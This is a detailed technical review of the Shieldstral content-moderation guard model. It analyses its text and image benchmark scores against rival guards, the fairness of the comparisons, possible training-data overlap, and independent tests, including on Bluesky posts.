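Shieldstral leads GPT-OSS-Safeguard on seven of the 15 published splits and trails on eight. Nine of the 15 gaps are under two points. The two largest are a 12.0-point lead for Shieldstral on Aegis v2 responses and a 13.6-point deficit on RTP-LX prompts.

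Shieldstral averages higher than GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the card's eleven English splits (86.8% against 85.2%) but lower on the four multilingual ones (81.7% against 85.4%).

The model card leaves out the original Aegis, SimpleSafetyTests and SafeRLHF, three English splits that count towards the headline average. On the 15 published splits, Shieldstral is ahead of GPT-OSS-Safeguard by an average of 0.2 points. If the headline figure is a plain average of all 18, GPT-OSS-Safeguard must have done better on the missing three, by about a point on average.

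Shieldstral's most impressive result is probably on ToxicChat. Only 362 of the 2,853 messages are harmful, so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 22.5%. Mistral does not publish precision and recall for this benchmark, but if both were 84.1%, Shieldstral would catch about 304 of the harmful messages and wrongly flag about 58 of the 2,491 harmless ones, or 2.3%.

### Why 99.4% on HarmBench says little

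Shieldstral's highest score in the table, on HarmBench prompts, is also the least informative. Rao and colleagues count 239 prompts in this split, all of them harmful. Mistral appears to have used the same set, since its 841 HarmBench examples equal the 239 prompts plus the 602 responses that Rao and colleagues list.

With no harmless prompts, a model can't raise a false alarm. Everything it flags is a real violation, so its precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall, R:

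F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

An F1 of 0.994 gives a recall of 0.994 / 1.006, or 98.8%, so Shieldstral missed three of the 239 prompts. GPT-OSS-Safeguard's F1 of 0.945 works out to 25 misses. The difference in recall is real, but a program that flagged every message would score 100%. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard a score of 100% on its strict reading.

SimpleSafetyTests has the same limitation because all 100 of its prompts are harmful. A model can therefore score higher on two of the 18 splits in Mistral's average by flagging more, with no penalty for flagging too much.

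### What "seven times" measures

Mistral's ratio compares total parameters. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is a further-trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That is 7.0 times 3 billion, but 5.5 times the full 3.8 billion that Mistral lists for Shieldstral.

Total size is also a poor guide to how much computation each model does, because gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 32 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks four of them for each token, so only 3.6 billion of the model's 20.9 billion parameters are active for any one token. Shieldstral uses its whole language model for every token, which is 3.4 billion parameters when there is no image.

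| Measure | Shieldstral | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, with Shieldstral counted as 3B | 3B | 20.9B | 7.0 |
| Total parameters, with the vision encoder | 3.8B | 20.9B | 5.5 |
| Parameters active for each token of text | 3.4B | 3.6B | 1.1 |
| Tokens generated for each verdict | 1 | About 1,600 | About 1,600 |

The last row uses the average that Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured for GPT-OSS-Safeguard at high reasoning effort, the setting Mistral used in its tests. The two models do almost the same amount of computation per token, but Shieldstral needs less in total because it generates far fewer tokens.

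A model's computation is roughly proportional to its active parameters times the number of tokens it reads and writes. For a 500-token request, GPT-OSS-Safeguard takes about 4.4 times as much computation as Shieldstral, because it processes about 2,100 tokens with 3.6 billion active parameters, while Shieldstral processes 500 with 3.4 billion. At low effort, where Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured an average of 199 written tokens, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

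The difference in waiting time is much larger, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guard for AI agents that can write out its reasoning or classify content directly. On a single A100 graphics card, reasoning took 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per item, roughly a hundred times as long as direct classification, which took 45 to 57 milliseconds.

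A guard model's speed can depend more on how many tokens it writes than on how many parameters it has. In speed tests for *GLiGuard* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma ran faster than much smaller Qwen3Guard models because it wrote only "Yes" or "No". Shieldstral's speed advantage should therefore be modest over rivals that write a short label. Llama Guard 4, for example, writes an average of 3.4 tokens and took 62 milliseconds in tests for *RealGuard* (2026).

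A small model matching a larger one is also less surprising among guard models than in many other areas of AI. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 88.1% on the Qwen team's English prompt benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 90.0%, and Llama Guard 4, twenty times the size of the smallest Qwen3Guard, averages 75.9%. GLiGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, comes within 1.7 points of the best average for prompts in its developers' tests. Training data and how well a model's rules match the benchmark's labels seem to matter more than size on these tests.

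Mistral's comparison would therefore be fairer if it emphasised that Shieldstral answers in a single token. Shieldstral reaches the same average as a model that has a similar number of active parameters but writes hundreds of tokens before each verdict. The shorter output saves an operator money and time, whatever the ratio of total parameters.

### Detecting refusals

An operator can use a refusal detector to find out whether a chatbot declined a request, which a classifier for harmful content can't show. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to "kill a Python process", meaning to stop a computer program. A helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so the classifier gives them the same label.

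Some responses are hard even for people to classify. Rao and colleagues count it as a refusal when a chatbot completes three tasks and declines a fourth, and as compliance when it begins with a warning and then helps anyway.

| Benchmark | Shieldstral | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 90.3% | 93.9% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| XSTest | 94.6% | 94.9% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
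| PolyGuard | 89.5% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 89.6% |

These are good scores. In Rao and colleagues' tests, a simple program that searches for typical refusal phrases had an F1 of 66.3% on WildGuardTest and 71.0% on XSTest. Shieldstral is about level with Qwen3Guard.

But GPT-OSS-Safeguard beats Shieldstral on all three benchmarks, by an average of 2.2 points. Mistral says in its announcement that Shieldstral "matches or outperforms open guard models up to 7× its size" in areas including refusal detection. That is accurate for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters but not for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is seven times as large as Shieldstral.

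### Languages

Calvi and colleagues also report PolyGuard and RTP-LX results by language. The table below shows F1 for nine of the twelve languages Mistral lists as supported, plus Indonesian, which it does not list.

| Language | Shieldstral, prompts | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, prompts | Shieldstral, responses | GPT-OSS-Safeguard, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
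| Spanish | 86.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Italian | 85.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| French | 85.6% | 86.2% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Russian | 84.4% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Chinese | 83.5% | 87.4% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| Japanese | 83.0% | 85.1% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Korean | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| Arabic | 77.9% | 83.9% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Indonesian | 55.5% | 78.5% | 94.1% | 95.0% |

Shieldstral scores within two points of GPT-OSS-Safeguard on responses in every language. On prompts, it ties for the highest English score among the ten models but trails GPT-OSS-Safeguard in every other language. The gap is under a point in Spanish, Italian and French, about four points in Chinese and Korean, and six in Arabic. The Arabic gap matters most for operators because Mistral tells them that Shieldstral supports Arabic.

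Three other supported languages, German, Portuguese and Dutch, have no separate scores. Calvi and colleagues group all the languages outside the table as "Others", where Shieldstral averages 68.7% on prompts and GPT-OSS-Safeguard averages 82.3%. This group includes languages that Mistral doesn't claim to support, so Shieldstral may score much higher than its average on German, Portuguese and Dutch.

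The Indonesian score seems to come from RTP-LX alone, while the English score combines two benchmarks. The Qwen team's strict and loose results for Indonesian on RTP-LX, 75.3% and 54.9%, average exactly to the 65.1% that Mistral reports for Qwen3Guard. Shieldstral's drop from 91.4% in English to 55.5% in Indonesian may therefore partly reflect a harder test. But a harder test can't explain the whole drop, since GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 23 points higher than Shieldstral in Indonesian.

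Qwen3Guard's score differs by 20 points between the two readings, which suggests that many of the Indonesian prompts are borderline. If Shieldstral scores such prompts just under 0.5, a lower threshold could recover much of the loss. Mistral does not report precision and recall by language, so an operator would have to test this on labelled examples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard or Nemotron 3.5, which scored 77.0%, would be a safer starting point for a service with many Indonesian users.

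### How much chance could explain

Calvi and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and some of the test sets are small. Only 78 of the 446 responses in XSTest are harmful. At Shieldstral's level of performance, one more mistake changes the F1 by about 0.6 points, twice the gap between Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on those responses. ToxicChat is larger, but by a rough calculation, chance would still typically move Shieldstral's score by about 1.5 points.

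The average varies less because errors on different splits partly cancel. By the same rough method, chance would typically move it by about 0.3 points. Shieldstral leads Qwen3Guard by 0.9 points, which is probably more than luck in the choice of test examples, but a change in how Mistral set up the tests could erase a lead this small.

The average may also count much of the same material twice, because PolyGuard appears to be largely a translation of WildGuardTest. PolyGuard has 29,240 examples in 17 languages, or 1,720 per language, and WildGuardTest has 1,725.

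Human annotators often disagree about the right answer, too. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues had three people judge each item and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. They used the majority verdict and discarded items without one, but a model can still lose points for matching a reasonable minority view. This may be why Shieldstral, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3Guard all score about 80% on the responses.

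### Different settings for each rival

The models work in different ways, so Mistral had to choose settings for each. It ran GPT-OSS-Safeguard at high reasoning effort, turned reasoning off for Nemotron 3.5, averaged Qwen3Guard's strict and loose readings, and used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma and Shieldstral.

Other teams' results let us check some of these choices. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the smaller model scores 79.9% on ToxicChat and 82.9% on OpenAI Moderation. Mistral reports 79.8% and 84.0% for the same model, so it does not seem to have put its main rival at a disadvantage on those two benchmarks. Mistral's scores for Llama Guard 4 are also within 1.3 points of the Qwen team's on all eleven English splits that both teams report.

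ShieldGemma is the exception, scoring lower in Mistral's tests than in the Qwen team's on all eleven of the same splits, by almost ten points on average. The two teams may have chosen different safety principles or combined the scores for several principles differently. ShieldGemma would probably still be in last place with ten more points, but its 54.7% can't be taken as a fair measure of the model.

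Shieldstral's lead over Qwen3Guard depends on one setting. Averaging Qwen3Guard's two readings gives 67.3% on RTP-LX prompts, while the Qwen team reports 85.0% for the strict reading, on a wider set of languages. Using the strict score instead would raise Qwen3Guard's overall average from 84.0% to about 85.0%, level with Shieldstral. An operator looking for toxic language would have good reason to use the strict reading.

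Choosing the better reading for every benchmark would instead be unfair to Shieldstral, since Mistral did not adjust its threshold in the same way. The benchmarks differ in strictness. The Qwen team notes that some leave borderline prompts unflagged because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others flag them at once. *FlexGuard* (2026) measures the effect of strictness by testing guards against strict, moderate and loose labels. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 83.0% with strict labels and 67.1% with loose ones.

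Shieldstral is more consistent. With one threshold, it slightly beats Qwen3Guard's better reading on both ToxicChat, which has permissive labels, and Aegis v2 prompts, where Qwen3Guard's strict reading does better. Its instructions may have helped, though. Calvi and colleagues trained it with instructions tailored to each dataset, and they don't list the ones they used for each benchmark. If the test instructions resembled those used in training, they could have indicated which dataset's standard to apply.

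The paper also omits the policy that Mistral gave GPT-OSS-Safeguard for each text benchmark, although the model judges content by the policy it receives. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 84.4% on Aegis v2 prompts but only 75.2% on Aegis v2 responses, where Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and Nemotron 3.5 scored 85% to 87%. A policy that didn't fit the dataset's labels could explain the low score. If GPT-OSS-Safeguard had scored 85% on the responses, its overall average would be about half a point higher, which would put it ahead of Shieldstral instead of tied with it.

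### Did Shieldstral train on the benchmarks' own data?

Mistral says in the announcement and the technical report that it kept all test samples out of training. If so, Shieldstral could not have memorised the answers, but it may still have learned some benchmarks' labelling conventions from their training portions.

The published scores fit this suspicion. Six of the eleven English splits on the model card come from datasets with a training portion: ToxicChat, BeaverTails, and the prompts and responses of WildGuardTest and Aegis v2. Shieldstral beats GPT-OSS-Safeguard on five of these and averages 3.3 points higher across all six. It leads on only one of the other five splits, which come from collections made for testing. That split is HarmBench prompts, where a model can't lose points for false alarms.

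With so few splits, this could be a coincidence. A similar pattern would appear if GPT-OSS-Safeguard's policy didn't match some datasets' labels. The gap on Aegis v2 responses also accounts for more than half of the 3.3 points. Still, training on similar data can have a large effect. WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points when Rao and colleagues removed real user-chatbot conversations from its training data, even though those conversations came from other datasets.

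Training on these portions would be normal practice. WildGuard's developers, for example, built their training and test sets together. But such training would make the scores a less reliable guide to performance on an operator's own content. Mistral also compared versions of Shieldstral on validation data from Aegis v2 before choosing the final one, which may have given the model a further small advantage on that dataset.

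Safety datasets often contain prompts from one another, which makes it harder to keep test samples out of training data. SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails, and both BeaverTails and the original Aegis include prompts from an earlier dataset, HH-RLHF. A prompt in one benchmark's test set can therefore appear in another dataset's training set, perhaps with a different response. Calvi and colleagues do not describe a search for such duplicates, and outside researchers can't run one until Mistral names the datasets it used.

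## How well does it judge images?

Shieldstral has the highest average image score of the six models Mistral compared, and its lead is larger than on text. The three benchmarks behind that average mostly test whether an image is harmful in itself. Shieldstral does much worse when an ordinary request becomes dangerous because of what the image shows. Mistral has not tested whether the model changes its verdict on an image when the rule changes.

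### Why unsafe images are scarce

Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 4.5 million image examples, a tenth of the number it took from public text datasets. Mistral could not generate unsafe images with a language model, and according to *Shieldstral*, public datasets of unsafe images are fewer and smaller than those for text and cover fewer kinds of harm.

*UnsafeBench*, one of Mistral's test sets, helps explain why such datasets stay small. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected its 12,932 images and labelled them all themselves so that nobody else had to look at them. They share the set only on request and only for research. It contains no images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal even to possess.

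Image generators could supply more unsafe images for training. Qu and colleagues cite an estimate that malicious users get unsafe content from generators in 16% to 51% of attempts. But generated images differ from photographs in quality, style and layout, and classifiers trained only on photographs did worse on generated images. Classifiers trained mostly on generated images could do worse on photographs. Calvi and colleagues do not report whether they used any generated images.

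### Getting 4.5 million examples from limited data

Mistral's team combined three kinds of dataset: images that violate moderation rules, images known to be clean, and general collections for recognising or locating objects. The general collections provide a large number of harmless images as examples of safe content, as well as image questions unrelated to moderation.

The team couldn't easily alter the images, so it varied the questions. A language model wrote about 2,000 questions for 14 categories of visual harm, covering sexual content, violence, hate and illegal content. About 30% are the inverse questions described earlier, which stop Shieldstral from learning to answer "yes" to every question about a violent image.

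The language model also wrote near-miss questions, which ask about a category close to the one the image violates. A photo of a street fight might come with a question about self-harm, to which the answer is "no". These work like the sibling questions in the text data, but the training taxonomy for text has 73 narrow categories, while the one for images has 14. Those 14 may not cover an operator's rule about licence plates or counterfeit logos.

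Finally, a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, scored every pair of image and question, and the team removed pairs that looked mislabelled, using different cut-offs for violations and safe examples. For example, if the score ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the image matches the question, the team might drop a violation only if it scored below 0.1, but drop a safe example if it scored above 0.3. (These numbers are invented, as Mistral does not publish the real ones.) This makes sense because violations are rare and losing a few thousand safe images does little harm.

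The "no" pairs most likely to fail the strict cut-off are probably harmless images that resemble violations, such as a surgical photo paired with a question about gore. These images are also the most likely to cause false alarms, so Shieldstral may have been trained on too few of them.

### Results on three benchmarks

The F1 scores below come from Mistral, and the averages are calculated from those scores. OmniGuard is a guard model that handles several kinds of media and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

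| Model | VLGuard | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 97.7% | 81.8% | 72.0% | 83.8% |
| OmniGuard 7B | 88.5% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B | 84.2% | 67.7% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 69.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 71.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 4B | 61.3% | 54.9% | 56.2% | 57.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 59.9% | 30.8% | 21.9% | 37.5% |

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, a dataset for training chatbots to refuse harmful requests about images and testing whether they do. Its test set has 558 safe and 442 unsafe images, drawn from collections of memes, misleading advertisements, private photos and harmful objects. If Shieldstral's errors were evenly split, its score of 97.7% would mean about ten missed violations and about ten false alarms.

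ShieldGemma 2 scored 61.3% on VLGuard, the same score a model would get by flagging every image. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that ShieldGemma 2 could hardly tell safe images from unsafe ones in Mistral's set-up.

Zong and colleagues paired each safe image with both a harmless and a harmful instruction, which makes 1,558 pairs in all. Mistral lists only 1,000 examples, so it probably used each image once. It's unclear which instructions Mistral included, if any, so we can't tell from the 97.7% how well Shieldstral detects a harmful request about a harmless picture.

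UnsafeBench is harder. Qu and colleagues built it by searching a web image collection and a gallery of AI-generated art for 158 phrases linked to 11 kinds of harm, from hate to spam, so even the safe images turned up in a search for something unsafe. Human judges often disagreed about the images, with a kappa of 0.47, slightly lower than for WildGuardTest's text. Given this difficulty, Shieldstral's 81.8% is a strong result.

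Shieldstral's results also compare well with those reported by other teams. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports 72.2% on UnsafeBench for its own model, SafeGuard-VL, and 47.3% for ShieldGemma 2. Mistral reports a higher score for ShieldGemma 2 than that paper does, so it doesn't seem to have understated this competitor's performance.

Mistral doesn't break down Shieldstral's 81.8% by type of harm. The classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested had an average F1 close to 80% on sexual and shocking images but below 60% on hate, harassment and self-harm. An operator who mainly worries about hateful symbols can't tell whether Shieldstral has the same weakness.

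LlavaGuard is both a benchmark and a family of models. For *LlavaGuard* (2024), Helff, Friedrich and colleagues had experts give each image a safety rating, a category and a written rationale, then trained models to judge images against policies that an operator can adjust. Their 7-billion-parameter model beats Shieldstral by 9.4 points on this benchmark but loses by 18 and 28 points on the other two. It probably benefits from having learned the benchmark's labelling conventions.

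Some of the LlavaGuard images were no longer available, so Mistral scored the models on the rest, which it lists as 720 images. Song and colleagues list 824 for the same benchmark. If both counts refer to the same version, about one in eight was missing. With so few images, Shieldstral's 0.3-point lead over OmniGuard probably reflects a difference of one or two images.

Shieldstral may have had a similar advantage on the benchmarks where it leads. VLGuard has a training set of 2,000 images, and UnsafeBench has one of 8,109. Mistral doesn't name its image datasets either, so outsiders can't tell whether it used these sets. It would have had a strong reason to use them, because there are so few public datasets of unsafe images.

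### Rivals built for conversations

Llama Guard 4's scores are very low, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform in a chatbot. It is prompted to judge the last message of a conversation, and a disturbing picture with no request attached doesn't fit that format well. Calvi and colleagues explain its low scores, and those of Nemotron 3.5, the same way.

Results on a newer benchmark, JudiBench, support this explanation. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark, which contains users' requests and chatbots' proposed answers, many of them about images. The paper tests Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4 on judging whether a chatbot should go ahead or hold back. The scores below are for cases with a single image, and each is the average of the F1 scores for "go ahead" and "hold back".

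| Model | Requests | Proposed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| JudiAct | 87.9% | 91.5% |

In this setting, Mistral's 46-point average lead over Llama Guard 4 shrinks to two points on requests, and Llama Guard 4 is ahead on answers. JudiAct is the guard model that He and colleagues trained for these decisions, so its lead is unsurprising.

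He and colleagues also ran the models on two public datasets of conversations about images. On BeaverTails-V, which contains answers, Shieldstral scored an F1 of 76.5%, close to the 77.9% of SafeAtlas-4B, a guard model of about the same size. On SPA-VL, it scored 68.1% on requests and 66.8% on answers, while SafeAtlas-4B scored 80.7% and 73.3%. Mistral's claim to a new state of the art therefore holds for the models and benchmarks it chose, but not for all kinds of image moderation.

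### When the harm lies in the combination

In Mistral's training data, as noted earlier, an image with text counts as unsafe if either part is. With 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the rule is

label of the whole = max(label of the image, label of the text)

This makes it easy to label millions of examples, and it works when one part is clearly harmful. But some content is more or less harmful as a whole than its parts are separately. The examples below are invented, except for the lift example, which comes from the introduction to He and colleagues' paper.

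| Image | Text | Label under the rule | Better judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violent assault | "Good morning" | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A garden | A racist insult | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A racist poster | A museum's note on the history of segregation | Unsafe | Probably acceptable |
| Flames and smoke in a building | "Where is the lift?" | Safe, if neither part breaks a rule | Dangerous to answer as asked |

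In the last case, directions to the lift could get the user killed, even though the question is innocent and a picture of a fire isn't forbidden content. Mistral's rule labels a pair safe whenever the text and image are each safe on their own. It would therefore mislabel any such pair in the data, and it never produces a training example that teaches the model to recognise this kind of danger.

He and colleagues test for this kind of harm by pairing each of two images with each of two requests. In one set, one image shows a lifting sling with visible damage and the other shows a sling without any. The user wants either to hoist a crate with the sling or to use it in a lesson without a load. The annotators marked a risk from the combination only when the user wanted to hoist the crate with the damaged sling.

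Mistral's rule can't produce that pattern. The image of the damaged sling is safe with the lesson, so the rule must count that image as safe. The request to hoist a crate is safe with the other image, so the rule must count that request as safe too. It therefore labels the damaged-sling image and the hoisting request as safe when they appear together.

Shieldstral could still have learned some of this skill elsewhere. Its base model could already relate text to images, and some of the source datasets may have labels that people assigned to a whole meme or post. He and colleagues report Shieldstral's results on MSSBench, which pairs the same request with a safe scene and an unsafe one, but not on the crossed sets.

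In this test, a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered the requests, and each guard model could replace the answer with a refusal. JudiAct could also ask for a more cautious answer or for more information. The table shows how often the final answer was appropriate when the guard checked the request first. "Physical tasks" are instructions to act in places such as a home or workshop.

| Guard | Chat, safe scene | Chat, unsafe scene | Physical tasks, safe scene | Physical tasks, unsafe scene |
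|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 29.3% | 97.6% | 5.5% |
| Shieldstral | 96.5% | 30.5% | 97.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 96.2% | 29.5% | 97.6% | 12.6% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 68.8% | 67.7% | 95.0% | 16.8% |
| JudiAct | 95.8% | 30.5% | 69.0% | 63.4% |

Adding Shieldstral made almost no difference. By these percentages, it improved the outcome in about 7 of 600 unsafe chat scenes and 2 of 380 unsafe physical tasks. When it checked the finished answer instead of the request, the results were the same as with no guard.

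Most of the other guards also did badly. JudiAct did no better than Shieldstral on unsafe chat scenes. It did much better on physical tasks, but made many more mistakes in safe scenes. GuardReasoner-Omni caught more of the unsafe chat scenes but also blocked many harmless requests. Guards trained in other ways have much the same problem as Shieldstral, so Mistral's labelling rule can't be the only reason for its poor result.

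On VLSBench, a test of requests that come with risky images, Shieldstral raised the share of safe final answers from 58.6% to 75.8%, while Llama Guard 4 raised it only to 59.6%. This fits Mistral's results, in which Shieldstral is good at recognising images that are harmful by themselves.

JudiBench also tests whether a guard can choose the right response from four options: allow the request, answer with a warning, ask for more information, or refuse. The user in the burning building, for example, needs a warning and directions to a safe exit rather than a refusal. To test Shieldstral, He and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question about each action and took the one with the strongest "yes". Its average F1 was 22.0% on requests and 19.7% on answers, the lowest of the eight models.

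That is a harsh test for a model trained to answer one question at a time, because comparing its scores for four separate questions can easily lead to the wrong action. An operator could instead ask about the request and the image together, such as "Would following this request be dangerous in the scene shown?" This might work better than a general safety question, but the operator would have to test it, because it differs from the image questions that Mistral describes.

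### Keeping the image and changing the rule

Mistral's test of unfamiliar rules contains only text. A model can score well on Mistral's three image benchmarks by learning what people usually consider unsafe, so they don't show whether it can apply unfamiliar rules to images. To test whether a model follows the operator's rule, a researcher has to keep the image the same and change the rule so that the right answer changes.

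Song and colleagues' benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, does this with 265 images, 28 policies and 2,000 test cases. For instance, one policy allows nudity in medical or educational images, while another, for a family service, bans all nudity. Nearly every image is acceptable in some test cases and forbidden in others.

To create the labels, Song and colleagues had three AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and took the majority answer. A program then applied each policy to those facts. Any difference in an image's label between two policies therefore comes from the written rules, not from an annotator seeing the picture differently.

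The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases with the same image and type of risk but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it judges both cases correctly. A model that always gives an image the same verdict scores zero, and random guessing would score about 25 out of 100.

| Model | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6% | 1.6 |
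| ShieldGemma 2 4B | 36.1% | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | 66.7% | 64.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9% | 72.1 |

The first three guards score far below a coin toss because they usually give an image the same verdict whatever the policy allows. GuardReasoner-VL's F1 does not reflect this. Shieldstral was not tested here, so its ability to follow a changed rule on images is unknown.

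Shieldstral's small size and short answers may not prevent it from following a changed policy. The smaller version of PolicyShiftGuard, a model Song and colleagues trained, can do so at about the same size, and it also answers in a few tokens without written reasoning. But PolicyShiftGuard's training included pairs in which one policy permits an image and another forbids it. Without the part of the training objective that compares the two, the larger version's F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. Mistral does not describe using such pairs. Its near-miss questions change the type of harm, and noticing that change is easier than deciding whether an exception applies to the same type.

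SafeEditBench, from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, varies both the image and the policy. The researchers took unsafe images from the LlavaGuard benchmark and used an AI image editor to change only the offending part, for example turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the images under five policies. The most permissive allows everything, while the strictest forbids even a couple embracing and classes 59% of the images as unsafe.

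Under the permissive policy, every flag is a mistake, yet QwenGuard-7B flagged about 84% of the images, and LlavaGuard-7B, which beat Shieldstral on the LlavaGuard benchmark, flagged about half. The researchers did not test Shieldstral under this policy either. An operator who needs an exception for medical or news images should test Shieldstral on images the exception covers before relying on it.

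## What have tests outside Mistral found?

Besides the image tests by He and colleagues, two research teams tested Shieldstral with their own written policies. Majumdar and colleagues used it to moderate posts on Bluesky, where it caught nearly every violation but also flagged about a third of ordinary posts. Ovalle and colleagues used it to review conversations with chatbots. Their results come close to Mistral's scores on most public benchmarks, but they suggest that Shieldstral often applied the benchmarks' definition of harm even when the policy it received used a different one.

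### Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 posts, many of them with images, in four sets of 1,000:

- Random posts are a sample of everything users posted between March and December 2025.
- Moderated posts already carry a label from Bluesky's own moderation service.
- Near-moderated posts closely resemble the moderated ones but have no label.
- Safe posts come from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities.

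Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one for each label, such as "rude", "threat" or "nudity". They flagged the post if any score passed 0.5.

They compared Shieldstral with Llama Guard 4 and two general-purpose models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and one from Mistral. All the results below use the Bluesky policy.

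| Posts | Unsafe, according to people | Flagged by Shieldstral | Shieldstral's precision | Shieldstral's recall | Shieldstral's F1 | Llama Guard 4's F1 | Llama 4 Scout's F1 | General Mistral model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 34.2% | 7% | 96% | 13% | 24% | 44% | 35% |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 96.0% | 85% | 97% | 91% | 73% | 92% | 91% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 64.8% | 51% | 96% | 67% | 58% | 76% | 75% |
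| Safe | 0% | 7.3% | 0% | – | – | – | – | – |

The percentages for random posts fit a scored set of 988 posts, 24 of them unsafe, which is slightly fewer than the 2.7% in the table implies. On those counts, Shieldstral caught 23 of the 24 and raised 315 false alarms. The general Mistral model caught 21 with 75 false alarms, and Llama Guard 4 caught 12 with 62. Bluesky's own service caught three and raised no false alarms.

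Shieldstral missed only one of 24 violations, which is a good result, but with so few unsafe posts, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. It might still be useful as a first filter, because a slower model or a human would then have to check only about a third of the posts.

The F1 of 91% on moderated posts is barely informative, because 83.7% of those posts are unsafe and a program that flagged every post would also score 91%. The near-moderated posts are more informative, since flagging everything would score only 51%. Shieldstral scored 67% on them, which is clearly better, but the two general-purpose models scored higher.

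### Why it raised so many false alarms

Shieldstral's precision was low only partly because violations are rare on Bluesky. It also flagged 33% of the harmless posts, whereas its ToxicChat score in Mistral's tests was consistent with flagging about 2.3% of harmless messages. At that lower rate, it would have raised about 22 false alarms on the random posts, and about half of its flags would have been right.

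Asking ten questions probably accounts for much of the difference. If each question wrongly flags a harmless post with probability q, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)^10

If its mistakes on different questions were independent, Shieldstral could flag 33% of harmless posts while wrongly flagging only 3.9% on each question. In practice, the mistakes probably overlap, because a photo that wrongly triggers the question about nudity may also trigger the one about sexual content. Some questions would then need an error rate above 3.9% for the total to reach 33%.

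The label "rude" is the most likely cause of Shieldstral's false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues don't break those down by label, but when they gave ten general-purpose models examples of past decisions instead of a detailed policy, "rude" caused 43% of all false alarms on random posts. With the same policy and the same ten questions, Shieldstral flagged only 7% of the posts from organisations, so something about ordinary users' posts must have triggered it, possibly casual swearing.

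Another possible cause is the tenth label, "other-unsafe", which covers anything problematic that the other nine leave out. The general-purpose models chose a single label from a list that included "no moderation", with instructions to use "other-unsafe" only as a last resort. Shieldstral had to decide separately whether "other-unsafe" applied to each post, and a "yes" was enough to flag it.

This set-up follows Mistral's advice to ask about one policy at a time. For an overall verdict, Mistral suggests a single broad question instead, which would have avoided adding up the false alarms from ten questions. But Majumdar and colleagues had a good reason to ask about each label, because they also wanted to know which one applied.

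The length of the policy in the Instruct field may also have been a problem. It runs to about 3,000 words and 177 rules, many of which are exceptions. For instance, crude language is acceptable if it is a figure of speech or expresses exasperation and does not attack anyone. The general-purpose models flagged far fewer random posts with the detailed rules than with only the short label definitions. Judging by its results, Shieldstral seems to recognise swearing but not apply the exception. Checking this would require running it with the short definitions alone to see whether it flags the same posts.

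Errors in the human labels can't explain Shieldstral's low precision. The two annotators initially disagreed about 31 of the randomly sampled posts, more than were finally labeled unsafe, which shows how subjective the task is. But even if all 31 were unsafe and Shieldstral had flagged every one, its precision would rise only to about 16%.

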